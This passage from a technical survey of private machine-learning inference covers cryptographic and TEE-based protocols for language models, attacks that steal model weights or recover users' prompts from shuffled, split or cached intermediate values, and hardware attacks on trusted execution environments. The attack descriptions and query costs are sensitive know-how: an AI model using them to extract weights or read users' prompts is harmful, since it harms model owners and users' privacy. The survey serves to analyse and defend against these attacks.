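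Muse's attack assumes that the service returns a score for every category. The attack in *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) needs only the name of the top-scoring category, which is the least a classifier can return. In tests on ResNet-18, a network with 11.7 million parameters that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, the attack took an average of 45.8 queries to recover each parameter, and the recovered weights were off by about 0.004%.

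Chen and Fan also compared the two attacks with earlier ones on ordinary interfaces:

| Attack | What the client sees | Deepest network | Queries per parameter | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface, training a copy | Category only | No limit | Less than 1 | A model with similar answers |
| Ordinary interface, solving for the weights | All scores | 4 layers | About 200 | A model with the same answers |
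| Muse | All scores | 10 layers | 1 divided by the number of categories | The exact weights |
| SEEK | Category only | No limit | About 50 | The exact weights |

These figures are rough. By these figures, Muse needs 2,000 times fewer queries than the attack in the second row for a network with ten categories, while Lehmkuhl and colleagues reported 312 times fewer. The depths don't match either, since Srinivasan and colleagues describe Muse's test networks as 100 times deeper than those in the earlier attack.

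Recovering the exact weights is impossible through an ordinary interface, because different weights can produce identical answers. For example, swapping two neurons along with their connections doesn't change the answers. But a copy that gives the same answers would serve a competitor just as well, so the more important advance is that the new attacks work on deeper networks. Training a copy still takes the fewest queries, although the result only resembles the original.

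Recovering all of ResNet-18 at SEEK's rate would take about 540 million queries. Chen and Fan counted queries but did not time the attack over a real private protocol. If each query took two and a half minutes, roughly what Cheetah needed for the larger ResNet50 over a wide-area connection, a client making one query at a time would need about 2,500 years. Many clients could divide the work, because SEEK recovers each layer independently.

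The owner would be in much more danger if the service returned all thousand scores. At the rate in the table, Muse's attack would need only about 12,000 queries, or three weeks at the same speed. This assumes that the attack works on a network with 18 layers, which is deeper than any in Chen and Fan's entry for Muse. Even so, returning only the category seems an easy and valuable precaution.

### How tags expose a changed share

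Chen and Fan also considered simpler defences. Shuffling the values in each layer before the client receives its shares makes their attack harder by only a constant factor. Making tampering detectable is a better remedy.

MASCOT, the protocol in the chemistry experiment, does this with tags whose key neither party knows. If only the client might cheat, the owner can hold the key. Suppose the parties calculate modulo 101, the client's share is 20, and the owner has chosen a secret key of 37 and a secret offset of 50. The client's tag is 20 × 37 + 50 = 790, which is 83 modulo 101. The parties compute the tag under encryption, so the client learns the tag but not the key or the offset.

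If the client later submits 23 instead of 20, the matching tag would be 93, which the client can't work out without the key.

In Fang, Zheng and Gu's *CRISP* (2026), a defence of this kind, the owner combines all the tag checks into one by giving each a random multiplier. The owner sends the client its own share of the final answer only if the combined check passes, so a client that cheats gets no answer to analyse.

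Oblivious transfer (OT) needs extra protection in these systems. Lehmkuhl and colleagues built their defence, also called Muse, on Delphi, which computes ReLU with garbled circuits. The client obtains the keys for its share of the input by OT. An ordinary transfer delivers whichever key the client requests, without checking that the request matches the share with the valid tag. Muse replaces it with a step that releases the keys only if the two match. The garbled circuit then prevents cheating, because the client can decrypt only the result for the keys it holds.

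The OT-based comparisons that made CrypTFlow2 efficient are harder to protect because, according to Fang and colleagues, almost every operation in them would need additional tags. Muse and its successors instead use garbled circuits or function secret sharing for the non-linear layers, so they lose the efficiency of OT where it had been most useful.

Another solution is to keep the client out of the intermediate steps. Chen and Fan point out that a client cannot alter intermediate values if the server runs the whole network under homomorphic encryption (HE), or if one garbled circuit covers the whole network. HE-only systems such as Cachemir therefore have this advantage as well as low traffic.

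### The price of protection

Most of Muse's additional work happens before the client's query arrives, in a preparation phase that the parties have to repeat for every query. Srinivasan and colleagues put the traffic in this phase at about 20 times Delphi's. The online phase, after the query arrives, takes 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as in the equivalent semi-honest protocol and sends 1.4 times as much data.

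*SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) estimates that Muse needs at least 15 times as much computation and communication as Delphi. The estimate fits the traffic better than the running time, since the slides show Muse's preparation taking only about 2.2 times as long as Delphi's. Delphi sent 3.17 GB to classify one thumbnail image in the CrypTFlow2 tests, so 15 times as much would be nearly 50 GB. Muse was still 13 to 21 times as fast as earlier protocols that protect against malicious parties, and it sent between a quarter and a half as much data.

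Almost 99% of Muse's traffic comes from the non-linear layers. With 44-bit numbers and 128-bit keys, protecting a single ReLU adds about 1.5 million bits to the garbled circuit, according to formulas from Xu, Han and colleagues. In *SIMC* (2022), Chandran, Gupta and colleagues reduced this to about 34,000 bits by masking the tags with the keys that come out of the garbled circuit, which avoids Muse's multiplications. On Muse's test networks, SIMC sent 23 to 29 times less data than Muse and was up to 11.4 times as fast, according to the SIMC paper's *Artifact Appendix*.

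SIMC 2.0 reduces the work further by using the garbled circuit only to find each number's sign and packing numbers more efficiently for homomorphic encryption. It was 2.3 to 4.3 times as fast as SIMC on several image networks.

In the linear layers, SIMC has to multiply the weights by both the values and their tags, which roughly doubles the computation. CRISP avoids this by using CKKS, which can encrypt complex numbers. It stores the value in the real part and the tag in the imaginary part, so one multiplication handles both. CRISP uses function secret sharing for the non-linear layers.

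Fang and colleagues compared CRISP with SIMC on a seven-layer network that classifies thumbnails:

| | SIMC | CRISP |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation time (seconds) | 32.8 | 16.4 |
| Preparation traffic (MB) | 4,063 | 78 |
| Online time (seconds) | 34.5 | 22.4 |
| Online traffic (MB) | 2,244 | 136 |

Chandran and colleagues describe SIMC in their title as secure "at Semi-Honest Cost". The accuracy of that description depends on which semi-honest system SIMC is compared with. In this test, SIMC sent about 6 GB in total, twice what Delphi sent on a similar network and roughly 20 times what CrypTFlow2 sent.

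CRISP's total of about 0.2 GB is even lower than CrypTFlow2's. However, its function keys must come from either a trusted third party, such as a dealer, or another two-party protocol that is secure against cheating, which would add overhead.

Fang and colleagues also found a possible leak in SIMC. If programmers make its garbled circuits more efficient in certain ways, such as reusing one circuit for several inputs, the client may learn the values that enter and leave the non-linear layers. In an experiment on one layer of a small network, those values were enough to recover the weights almost perfectly. This does not contradict SIMC's security proof, which covers only the basic protocol. But an optimisation that seems harmless can take a model owner's software outside what the proof covers.

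### Dishonest servers

None of these defences protects a client from a dishonest server, which might return made-up answers or substitute a worse model. *Fusion* (Dong, Weng and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by having the client mix several copies of each real query with public examples whose correct answers it already knows, then submit them all in random order. The server cannot tell which are which. A server that uses a poor model will get too many of the public examples wrong, and one that cheats only occasionally will probably give different answers to copies of the same query.

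Fusion needs no tags and was 48 times as fast as LevioSA, an earlier protocol for malicious parties. Classifying a photograph with ResNet50 over a wide-area connection took 8.7 minutes and 10.1 GB of traffic. Dong and colleagues note that this is faster than a semi-honest protocol they tested. But Cheetah, which is also semi-honest, ran the same network in less than a third of the time with less than a quarter of the traffic, so their comparison is a poor guide to the overhead of protecting against malicious clients.

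Fusion suits a hospital with a batch of scans better than a person with one question. It would be difficult to apply to a chatbot, because questions to a chatbot often have many acceptable answers. It also assumes that the client is semi-honest, so it does not stop attacks like the one Muse describes.

### Language models

Most transformer systems that protect against malicious parties use three servers. *Mosformer* (2025), by Cheng, Xia and colleagues, splits both the query and the weights among three servers and stays secure if one of them cheats. It runs BERT and GPT-2 without retraining, with an accuracy loss of at most 2%. The client provides the input and receives the output but takes no part in computing the layers between, so it has no intermediate shares to alter unless it also controls a server.

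Mosformer was 3.4 to 5.3 times as fast as two earlier three-server systems with the same kind of protection. Cheng and colleagues also report that its online phase was 1.2 to 9 times as fast as those of several semi-honest systems, including BOLT, BumbleBee and PUMA. The online figures exclude the generation of function keys, which Mosformer does in advance. Still, they suggest that, with three servers that don't collude, protection against a cheating server need not make the wait for an answer much longer.

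The two-party case is much less developed. In October 2025, Cheng and colleagues called malicious security for two-party transformer inference "an open and important challenge". The closest attempt is SMASH, which Das and colleagues class as a hybrid of HE and multi-party computation. Other recent two-party work still assumes that the client follows the protocol, including SecDTD, by Cai and colleagues, and *DegreeSpar* (2026), which reduces the computation in private transformers.

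The attacks have not been demonstrated on language models either. LLaMA-7B has about 600 times as many weights as ResNet-18, the largest network whose size is reported in the SEEK or Muse studies. At SEEK's rate, recovering all of LLaMA-7B would take more than 300 billion queries, which is infeasible at BumbleBee's speed of eight minutes per token. But Muse's attack needs fewer queries when each answer contains more scores, and a language model computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary. An owner who returned all of these scores might be much more exposed than one who returned only the chosen token.

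It is also unclear whether the attacks would work on a transformer. Both rely on properties of ReLU networks, and neither study tested attention, softmax or LayerNorm. Chen and Fan expect SEEK to work with activation functions that are linear over only part of their range, such as swish (also called SiLU), which LLaMA uses. They have not shown this experimentally, and rounding errors or the approximations in private transformers might interfere.

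An attacker may not need all the weights, however. Many companies start with a public model and train it further on their own data. *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (Rathee, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps the early layers public and changes only the last few, or adds small private matrices to the public ones. This makes private inference 3.6 to 11.3 times as fast and leaves far fewer secret weights for a malicious client to recover.

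## Attack studies: what leaks when everyone follows the rules

Clients and hosts that follow a protocol exactly can still learn some of each other's secrets. The client can learn about the weights from the answers, and the host can learn about the query from the number and size of the messages. Some systems also leave intermediate values partly readable to run faster, and researchers have recently broken several of these systems.

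### What the answers give away

In 2016, Florian Tramèr and colleagues copied models on commercial prediction services. On Amazon's service, they needed 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy a logistic regression model that recognised handwritten digits. On another service, BigML, they copied a decision tree with 4,013 queries in about 35 minutes. The services returned detailed probabilities with each prediction, so the client learned a lot about the model from each answer.

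Large language models have far too many weights to copy this way, but a client can still recover part of one. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final weight matrix of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, up to a change of coordinates, for less than $20 in queries. The attack also revealed that Ada represents each token with 1,024 numbers and Babbage with 2,048, which OpenAI had not published. They also found how many numbers the larger gpt-3.5-turbo uses per token, and estimated that recovering its final matrix would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

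The attack relied on detailed scores. A language model computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary by multiplying a much shorter list of numbers by its final matrix, and then picks one token. GPT-2 turns 768 numbers into 50,257 scores. A service that returns only GPT-2's chosen token reveals at most 16 bits per pass, but one that returns every score at 16-bit precision sends about 800,000 bits.

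Designers of private systems also have to choose whether to reveal the whole list of scores or only the chosen token. *STIP* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running a model on an untrusted cloud in which the user's device receives the whole list. Revealing only the chosen token would require another protected step to pick it.

Returning only text does not prevent distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The copy only resembles the original, but making it requires no access to scores or weights. Developers also routinely use distillation on their own models. *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (Rathee et al.), for example, uses it to bring a private model that needs less computation closer to the quality of an ordinary one. A protocol treats a customer who reads the answers the same as one who trains a rival model on them. To tell them apart,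 the owner would have to watch the queries, which private inference is meant to hide.

### Lengths, timing and architecture

Encryption hides a message's contents but not its length or arrival time. The owner can work out how many tokens an answer contains by counting the passes, and someone watching the network could probably do the same. Sometimes the length alone identifies the answer. If a service always refuses certain medical questions with the same 20-token sentence, a run of exactly 20 passes suggests that the client asked one of them.

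Padding would hide the answer's length, but extending a 50-token answer to 300 tokens adds 250 passes, which would take about 33 hours at BumbleBee's speed of eight minutes per pass.

*MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference*, by Rathee and colleagues, treats the architecture as public, like most of the field, but points out a less obvious leak in some other systems. Those systems use the owner's private training data to search for an architecture that runs well under encryption, so the architecture reveals something about the data. Rathee and colleagues avoid this by fixing their architecture in advance.

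Some papers model leaks that depend on the content of the query. SecDTD always discards half the tokens so that the number remaining reveals nothing, and SecMoE hides the choice of expert. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a server that counts how often each disguised token appears, but does not list measuring the length of a prompt or answer among its attacks. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that timing and memory access patterns can leak data from the TEE that STIP uses to protect the weights, but leave defences to whoever deploys the system.

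### Shuffling the intermediate values

Non-linear layers generate much of the traffic in private inference, but the functions they apply do not depend on the order of the numbers. Suppose an intermediate list contains 2, −1 and 0.5. The parties can shuffle the list while it is still protected, then reveal 0.5, 2 and −1 to one of them. That party computes the GELU of each number on an ordinary processor, getting 0.35, 1.95 and −0.16. The parties then split the results into shares again and restore the original order. Softmax and LayerNorm need all the numbers in a row together, but their order does not matter either.

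*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that shuffling reduces a non-linear layer from dozens of rounds of messages to two and makes whole systems tens of times faster. The argument for its security is that nobody could guess the right order, because even 100 numbers have more than 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders and a transformer's lists are usually longer.

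Three systems for language models use shuffling, and they reveal different things.

| System | What it reveals | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| PermLLM | Shuffled values at the non-linear steps | The user |
| Centaur | Shuffled values at the non-linear steps | The model developer |
| | Shuffled weights | The cloud server |
| STIP | Shuffled weights, and shuffled values in every layer | The cloud server |

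In STIP, the developer shuffles the model's weights before uploading them. The arithmetic still works as long as the inputs are in a matching order, just as 3 × 2 + 5 × 7 and 5 × 7 + 3 × 2 both equal 41. The developer tells the user which order to use for the input and how to unscramble the output. The user's device converts the prompt into lists of numbers, shuffles the numbers within each list to match, and sends the lists to the cloud, which runs the shuffled model like any other.

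STIP needs no approximations and is very fast. Yuan and colleagues report a latency of 31.7 milliseconds for LLaMA2-7B. They also used STIP for three months in a production service with a 70-billion-parameter model, where it added 12% to the latency, and they say nobody reported a privacy incident. The lack of reports is weak evidence of privacy, because a server could decode prompts from the values it received without leaving any sign.

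### Recovering prompts from shuffled values

*Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone who has a language model's weights and sees its intermediate values can recover the prompt almost perfectly. The same researchers extended the attack to shuffled values in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025). They tested it on 1,000 web texts of up to 50 tokens, using values from six layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and counted a recovery as successful only if every token was correct.

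Without shuffling, the attack recovered at least 99.7% of the texts at every layer. With both the numbers within each token's list and the lists themselves shuffled, it still recovered 99.0% to 99.9% of the texts from Gemma and 97.6% to 98.9% from Llama. Shuffling changes only the order of the numbers. The numbers themselves turned out to be practically unique to each text, so the attacker never has to guess the order.

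Thomas and colleagues tested the kinds of shuffling that PermLLM, Centaur and STIP use, not the complete systems, and concluded that all three are insecure. In Centaur and STIP, the server lacks the model's table for converting tokens into numbers. Thomas and colleagues argue that the server could work around this, but their main tests assumed it had full access to the weights.

The three systems had relied on different security arguments. *PermLLM* (2024) offers no information-theoretic proof but argues that the system leaks very little. It also mentions that someone could match shuffled values against candidate inputs, and responds that PermLLM reveals these values to the user, not to the model provider. This protects the prompt, which the user already knows, but gives the user information about the weights.

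*CENTAUR* (2024) relies partly on experiments. One attack recovered over 90.3% of the private text from unshuffled intermediate values, while the same attacks produced only garbled text from shuffled ones. But the attacks were designed for unshuffled values and weren't adapted to shuffling, so the experiments provide little evidence about an attacker who knows that the values are shuffled.

Yuan and colleagues, for STIP, and Centaur's designers both argue that the server can learn very little from the shuffled data. Their reason is statistical: on average, the shuffled data are no more strongly correlated with the original data than a single random weighted sum of the original would be. Thomas and colleagues reply that a single number can still identify its source, as a passport number identifies a person. They also prove that two different lists of intermediate values will very probably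 have different weighted sums.

Yuan and colleagues recommend changing the secret order from time to time. This would not stop Thomas and colleagues' attack, which worked even when every token had its own order. The 2026 version of STIP also multiplies each token's numbers by a random factor that changes with every query. The version Thomas and colleagues describe lacks this factor, so their results do not show whether it helps. Yuan and colleagues added the factor mainly to protect the weights.

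STIP also assumes that the developer and the cloud company do not collude. If the cloud company signed up as a user, it would learn the secret order and could read the prompts of everyone who shares that order. Yuan and colleagues suggest running several copies of the model, each with a different order, up to one copy per user.

### Recovering weights from shuffled values

The attack by Li and colleagues works in the opposite direction, with a client trying to recover the weights from shuffled intermediate values like those PermLLM's users see. The client follows the protocol and controls only its own prompts. The attack recovered close approximations of every kind of large weight matrix in the transformer layers of two small models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2. The recovered rows and columns were in a different order, which does not affect how the model works.

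They then measured how well the recovered models predict text. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts better.

| Perplexity of | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Recovered copy | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Copy after at most six minutes of further training | 32.43 | 21.15 |

The attack took 32,768 queries for Pythia-70m and about 49,000 for GPT-2. Li and colleagues estimate that this would cost less than a dollar per model, but they use the price of ordinary queries. Private queries would cost more and take longer. At three seconds per query, the speed PermLLM advertises, 49,000 queries would take about 41 hours.

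Li and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered weights become less accurate as models get larger, and they tested no model with more than about 124 million weights. The attack disproves the claim that the number of possible orders protects the weights, but it does not show that a client could copy a model with 70 billion weights. It also depends on the small random rounding errors that many protocols leave uncorrected to reduce traffic. Exact rounding, as in CrypTFlow2, might make the attack harder.

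### Splitting the model between two machines

In split inference, the client runs the model's first few layers on its own device and sends the resulting values to a server, which runs the rest. The server never receives the text, and most of the weights never leave the server. However, the server can read the values it receives, which are not even shuffled.

In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the prompt such a server could recover. They used general questions averaging 36 tokens and patient-doctor conversations averaging 112. On Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, over 99.7% of the tokens they recovered were correct on average. On Falcon3 models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, the figure was between 95.7% and 99.3%. The server needs the weights of the client's layers, which it would normally have if the model owner supplied them.

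Common defences, such as adding random noise or removing some of the values, did not prevent accurate recovery of the text. Fan and colleagues report that noise hides considerably more when it targets the directions that cause the largest errors in the recovered text, and that this slightly reduces the quality of the answers.

Some projects split a model across several participants' machines, which creates a similar leak. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) describes three attacks on this arrangement, tested on models including Llama-3.2 and Phi-3.5. Two recovered over 90% of the text, and the third usually recovered more than half. Early layers leaked more than later ones, but running more layers before handing over the values is not a reliable defence. Thomas and colleagues recovered nearly every prompt from layer 26 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

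### Disguising the whole model

Covariant obfuscation, a method that Lin and colleagues developed at ByteDance, changes the model and the prompt together. The client picks a secret substitution for the entire vocabulary, so that "lump" might always become "piano", and rearranges the model's input and output tables to match. The client also adds noise to the weights and applies other secret transformations to them, then uploads the disguised model. The server receives a scrambled prompt and returns a scrambled answer, which the client decodes.

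The client needs the original weights to prepare the model. A hospital could therefore use the method to run an openly available model on rented machines, but the method would not help an owner hide a model from customers.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which has 671 billion parameters. The protected model ran about as fast as the unprotected one and lost 0% to 3.5% in accuracy. Several attacks, including the one from *Hidden No More*, recovered fewer than 5% of the tokens. With several earlier methods of disguising prompts, accuracy fell by more than 30% and attackers still recovered over half the tokens.

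These results are much better than those of the shuffling systems, at a size that no cryptographic protocol has come near. But 5% of a 2,000-token medical record is 100 tokens, which could include a name or a diagnosis. Tests can also cover only attacks that exist at the time. Centaur's designers also published reassuring tests, five months before Thomas and colleagues' paper on shuffled values.

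KV-Cloak, which disguises stored KV caches, has already failed in this way. It mixes and shuffles the cache in blocks, typically of 16 tokens, which can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways. *When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that for some inputs, these orders produce only 16 distinguishable results, which was enough to expose the secret settings that KV-Cloak reuses from one request to the next.

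With those settings, Yi and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and recovered every token from 3,000 real chatbot prompts, though not the order of the tokens within each block. A language model could then restore the order well enough to recover most of the meaning. In a separate test with invented passwords, card numbers and other sensitive values, the attack picked the right value from 100 candidates 97.5% of the time.

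The attacker must be able to read the stored cache, as a cloud operator might, and have its own requests processed under the same secret settings as the victim's. When Yi and colleagues replaced the settings, recovery fell to 0.4% until they repeated the first stage of the attack. KV-Cloak's developers have confirmed the flaw. Yi and colleagues propose protecting the stored cache with standard encryption instead, but this wouldn't protect it during computation because the host has to decrypt the cache to use it.

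### Running part of the model outside the protocol

FLUTE encrypts only part of a 70-billion-parameter model, so its guarantee is weaker than that of full encryption. Das and colleagues leave it out of their size record for this reason. Attacks on split inference show that intermediate values can reveal almost the entire prompt, so a client would need to know which values the unencrypted part handles and who can read them. FLUTE therefore provides little evidence about whether full protection is practical for a model that large.

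In *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference*, Rathee and colleagues also move work outside the protocol, but only work that involves no secret weights. When the owner has retrained only the last layers of a public model, the client runs the unchanged lower layers on its own machine, as in split inference. But the client passes the result to the protocol as secret shares, so the owner cannot read it. Rathee and colleagues prove that this is secure against semi-honest parties. The client still learns which public model the owner started from and which layers changed.

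The private layers have to come last. Once a secret weight has affected a value, revealing that value could expose the weight, so every later non-linear step needs protection, even in a public layer. Scattering a few private weights throughout the model would therefore save little.

When the owner instead adds small private matrices to the public ones, only the private matrices need secure multiplications, because each party can multiply its own share by the public weights without communicating. For a public matrix of 3,200 by 3,200, the private ones might be 3,200 by 64 and 64 by 3,200. This takes about 410,000 secure multiplications per token instead of 10.2 million, or 25 times fewer.

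With this method, the models typically kept more than 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning, so the loss can be larger than the 1% or less that good approximations of GELU cause. The method also does not help a company that trained its whole model itself and wants to keep all of it secret.

### Which leaks cryptography can close

Cryptographic protocols such as BumbleBee never reveal intermediate values, so the attacks on shuffled and split models do not apply to them. But the shuffling systems are fast because they compute the non-linear steps on readable numbers. Hiding those numbers would bring back most of the traffic and delay that the designers wanted to avoid.

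The protocol can also hide lengths and architecture, but this takes more computation. Hiding lengths would make every short answer take as long as the longest one the service allows. To hide the architecture, the parties could evaluate a general circuit that can run any network up to a fixed size, with the owner's design as part of its secret input. A small model would then need at least as much computation as the largest one the circuit could handle.

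No protocol can stop the answers from revealing information about the model, because the client is supposed to receive them. Any owner who offers a model to the public accepts this leak, with or without encryption. The owner can slow down copying by returning only the chosen token, charging for each query or limiting queries per client. These measures also work under private inference, but a determined client can open several accounts, which is harder for the owner to notice without being able to read the queries.

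## What deployed services use, and what they need to see

No public AI service appears to run a large model with oblivious transfer or any other protocol that keeps the query encrypted throughout the computation. STIP, which its designers say handled real traffic for three months, shuffles the data instead of encrypting it. The large companies that promise not to read their users' prompts rely on trusted execution environments (TEEs). Many providers also want to detect harmful use of their models, which is hard to do when queries are hidden.

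### Small jobs in real products

Companies use HE and multi-party computation in products, but for far smaller tasks than running a language model. Apple's Photos app has used HE since 2024 to recognise landmarks. The phone uses a small neural network to turn part of a picture into a list of numbers, then encrypts the list and sends it to a server. The server compares the encrypted list with the lists for known landmarks, and the phone decrypts the scores and picks the best match. The server's comparison is in effect a matrix product, which HE handles well, while the phone does the non-linear work unencrypted. Microsoft's Edge browser uses HE to check saved passwords against a list of leaked ones without showing Microsoft the saved passwords.

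Some digital wallets use multi-party computation to protect the key that signs payments. Several machines each hold a share of the key and sign together without assembling it. A two-party signing protocol that Jack Doerner and colleagues published in 2018 uses oblivious transfer to multiply secret numbers, much as in the earlier example modulo 16. But a signature needs only a few multiplications, while applying one weight matrix in a small transformer to 128 tokens took 75 million.

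*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review that Google commissioned from the security firm NCC Group, gives digital signatures as an example of what these techniques can handle. It estimates that modern AI inference takes millions to billions of times more computation than that. It concludes that, for the foreseeable future, practical inference has to run on readable data and users have to trust the hardware's maker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic likewise judged in June 2025 that HE was not mature enough. Both documents are about systems built on TEEs, so neither source is neutral, but the measurements on large models support their conclusions.

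### How a client checks a remote machine

A TEE protects a prompt only if it is genuine and is running the promised program. The client checks both through remote attestation.

The processor holds a secret signing key that software outside the TEE cannot read. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a version in which the client sends the machine a fresh random number. The TEE computes a hash of its program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code, and signs the hash together with the random number. The client checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. The random number prevents the host from replaying an attestation it recorded before changing the software. The signed message can also include a new encryption key made inside the TEE, which lets the client encrypt its prompt so that only that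 program can read it.

A matching hash means little unless somebody has examined the program it was computed from. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend showing the source code to every party and building the program by a process that others can repeat exactly. Anyone can then compile the code and check whether the hash matches. If only the model owner can build the program, the client has to trust that the owner added nothing that copies prompts.

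The model computes on unencrypted data inside the TEE, so the slowdown is small. *Fortify Your Foundations* (2024) measured an overhead of less than 10% for Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. By comparison, Cachemir, which computes under HE, needed 1.61 minutes to generate a single token with a model of similar size.

### The services

Three large consumer services use this approach.

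| Service | What it does | Protected hardware | How outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Handles requests too demanding for the device | Apple's own chips, and since June 2026 also Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres | Apple publishes the software and gives researchers access to test machines |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Makes suggestions and summarises recordings on Pixel phones | AMD processors and Google's own AI chips | Google publishes fingerprints of the software; in November 2025 it was still planning to let experts inspect the attestations |
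| Meta's Private Processing | Summarises WhatsApp messages and runs a private chat mode | AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs | The phone compares the attestation with a third party's ledger |

In Meta's system, the phone encrypts each request with a temporary key that the company cannot access, according to Meta (2025). The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* reports that the private chat mode, Incognito Chat, saves no conversations on the servers, so users cannot reopen old ones.

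Google promises in *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) that nobody except the user can access the data, "including Google". Anderson and colleagues spent 100 working days on their review and concluded more narrowly that a rogue administrator should not be able to read anything, but that Google as a whole organisation could.

This is because the phone doesn't check the hardware's attestation itself. It encrypts the request so that only a key in Google's own key store can decrypt it. The key store decrypts only for a server with a permit from another Google system, Borg Prime, which checks the attestation. Google could therefore have Borg Prime issue a false permit to a server that copies the data. Google also designs the chips that run the model. Anderson and colleagues regard this power as unavoidable and know of no commercially reasonable safeguard that Google left out.

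The problem became harder for Apple when it moved some requests to Google's data centres, because Google now runs the machines. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes some extra precautions. Apple keeps a permanent record of every machine in the fleet, and if a component could leak user data when compromised, that component's attestation must rest on hardware from at least two independent vendors. Apple's devices also refuse any software that Apple has not approved. InfoQ (2026) reported that Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer of 2026 and kept its own servers running alongside Google's.

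Business services are following. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Cohere added TEEs to its Model Vault service and said it planned to publish the serving software for auditors to examine. On November 25, OpenAI began testing its Private Inference feature with a small group of business customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the feature is still in alpha and has no general release date.

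### Keeping weights from the host

These services mainly protect the query, but a TEE can also hide the weights from the company that runs the machines, which ordinary two-party computation does not do. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose the following design:

1. The owner encrypts the weights, stores them in the cloud, and keeps the decryption key on a key server.
2. The program in the TEE sends the key server an attestation that includes a new public key.
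3. The key server checks that this is the approved program and sends back the decryption key, encrypted so that only the TEE can open it.
4. The TEE decrypts the weights and loads the model.

The design depends heavily on who controls the key server. The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient choice, but an intruder who took over the owner's cloud account could change the service's rules and decrypt the weights. The owner can avoid this risk by running the key server elsewhere, but that is difficult to engineer. The third choice is to make and keep the key inside the TEE. RAND, a US research institute, calls for this at its two highest security levels, which are meant to stop capable states from stealing dangerous models. At those levels, an owner may also want to prevent its own staff from accessing the weights.

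The weights also have to reach the graphics processors. NVIDIA's H100 can decrypt data inside its own protected memory. If an accelerator lacks this feature, data pass unencrypted between it and the main processor, an arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe as "not airtight".

The large consumer services provide little evidence about how well this reference design works. Google and Meta run their own machines, so they have no outside host to hide a model from. Apple now has one, but the promises in its announcement are about user data, not weights.

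*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different split, in which the weights stay with the cloud company that owns them and the client's data stay in a TEE that the client controls. The TEE does the non-linear steps and sends only masked numbers to the cloud for multiplication. Suppose the client's number is 12, the mask is 5 and the weight is 3. The cloud receives 17 and returns 51, and the TEE subtracts 15 to get 36, which is 12 × 3. The TEE never learns the weight. It gets the 15 by combining products that the cloud prepared earlier, in the same secret proportions it used to make the mask.

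In their tests, this reduced the share of tokens that known attacks recovered from over 97.5% to 1.34% without changing the model's output. The protection is weaker than ordinary secret shares provide. One of the security theorems assumes that every number in the mask is independent, but the system makes its masks by mixing a smaller set of rows that the cloud knows. The design also assumes that the cloud follows the protocol and nobody attacks the hardware.

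### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. They extracted secret keys and forged attestations using a device that costs under $1,000 and attaches to a server's memory. ChainSafe's *Privacy in LLMs*, which summarizes the survey by its employee Yaluhin, reports that the attack affected Intel and AMD TEEs and NVIDIA's protected mode for GPUs. Another attack published that autumn, Battering RAM, broke Intel and AMD protections with a device that cost about $50.

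A forged attestation is worse than a single leak, because clients can no longer tell a protected machine from an unprotected one. The attacker needs physical access to a server, which rules out most hackers but not the host, the party that the client and the model owner want protection from. Guards and cameras at a data centre help against intruders and dishonest employees, but not if the hosting company itself decides to look at the data.

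The chipmakers say their TEEs were never meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind, and ChainSafe reports that the companies plan no fix. Apple says it does not rely on TEEs alone against attackers with privileged access to the machine. Anderson and colleagues' review of Google's system excluded the AMD-based platform, so it is not evidence that the system withstands these attacks.

More ordinary failures have already exposed services that use TEEs. In November 2026 the security researcher HD Moore reported on a test in which fake secrets were planted in prompts to AI providers to see whether anyone tried to use them. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers, then disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which sells only TEE-based inference. Miller (2026) writes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that the breached server had been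 running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE. At NEAR AI, another such provider, an attacker ran malicious code between November 6 and 8. The TEE hardware worked as intended in that case. The root cause was a flaw in an open-source program running inside the TEE, which the attacker reached through a second flaw in NEAR AI's own software.

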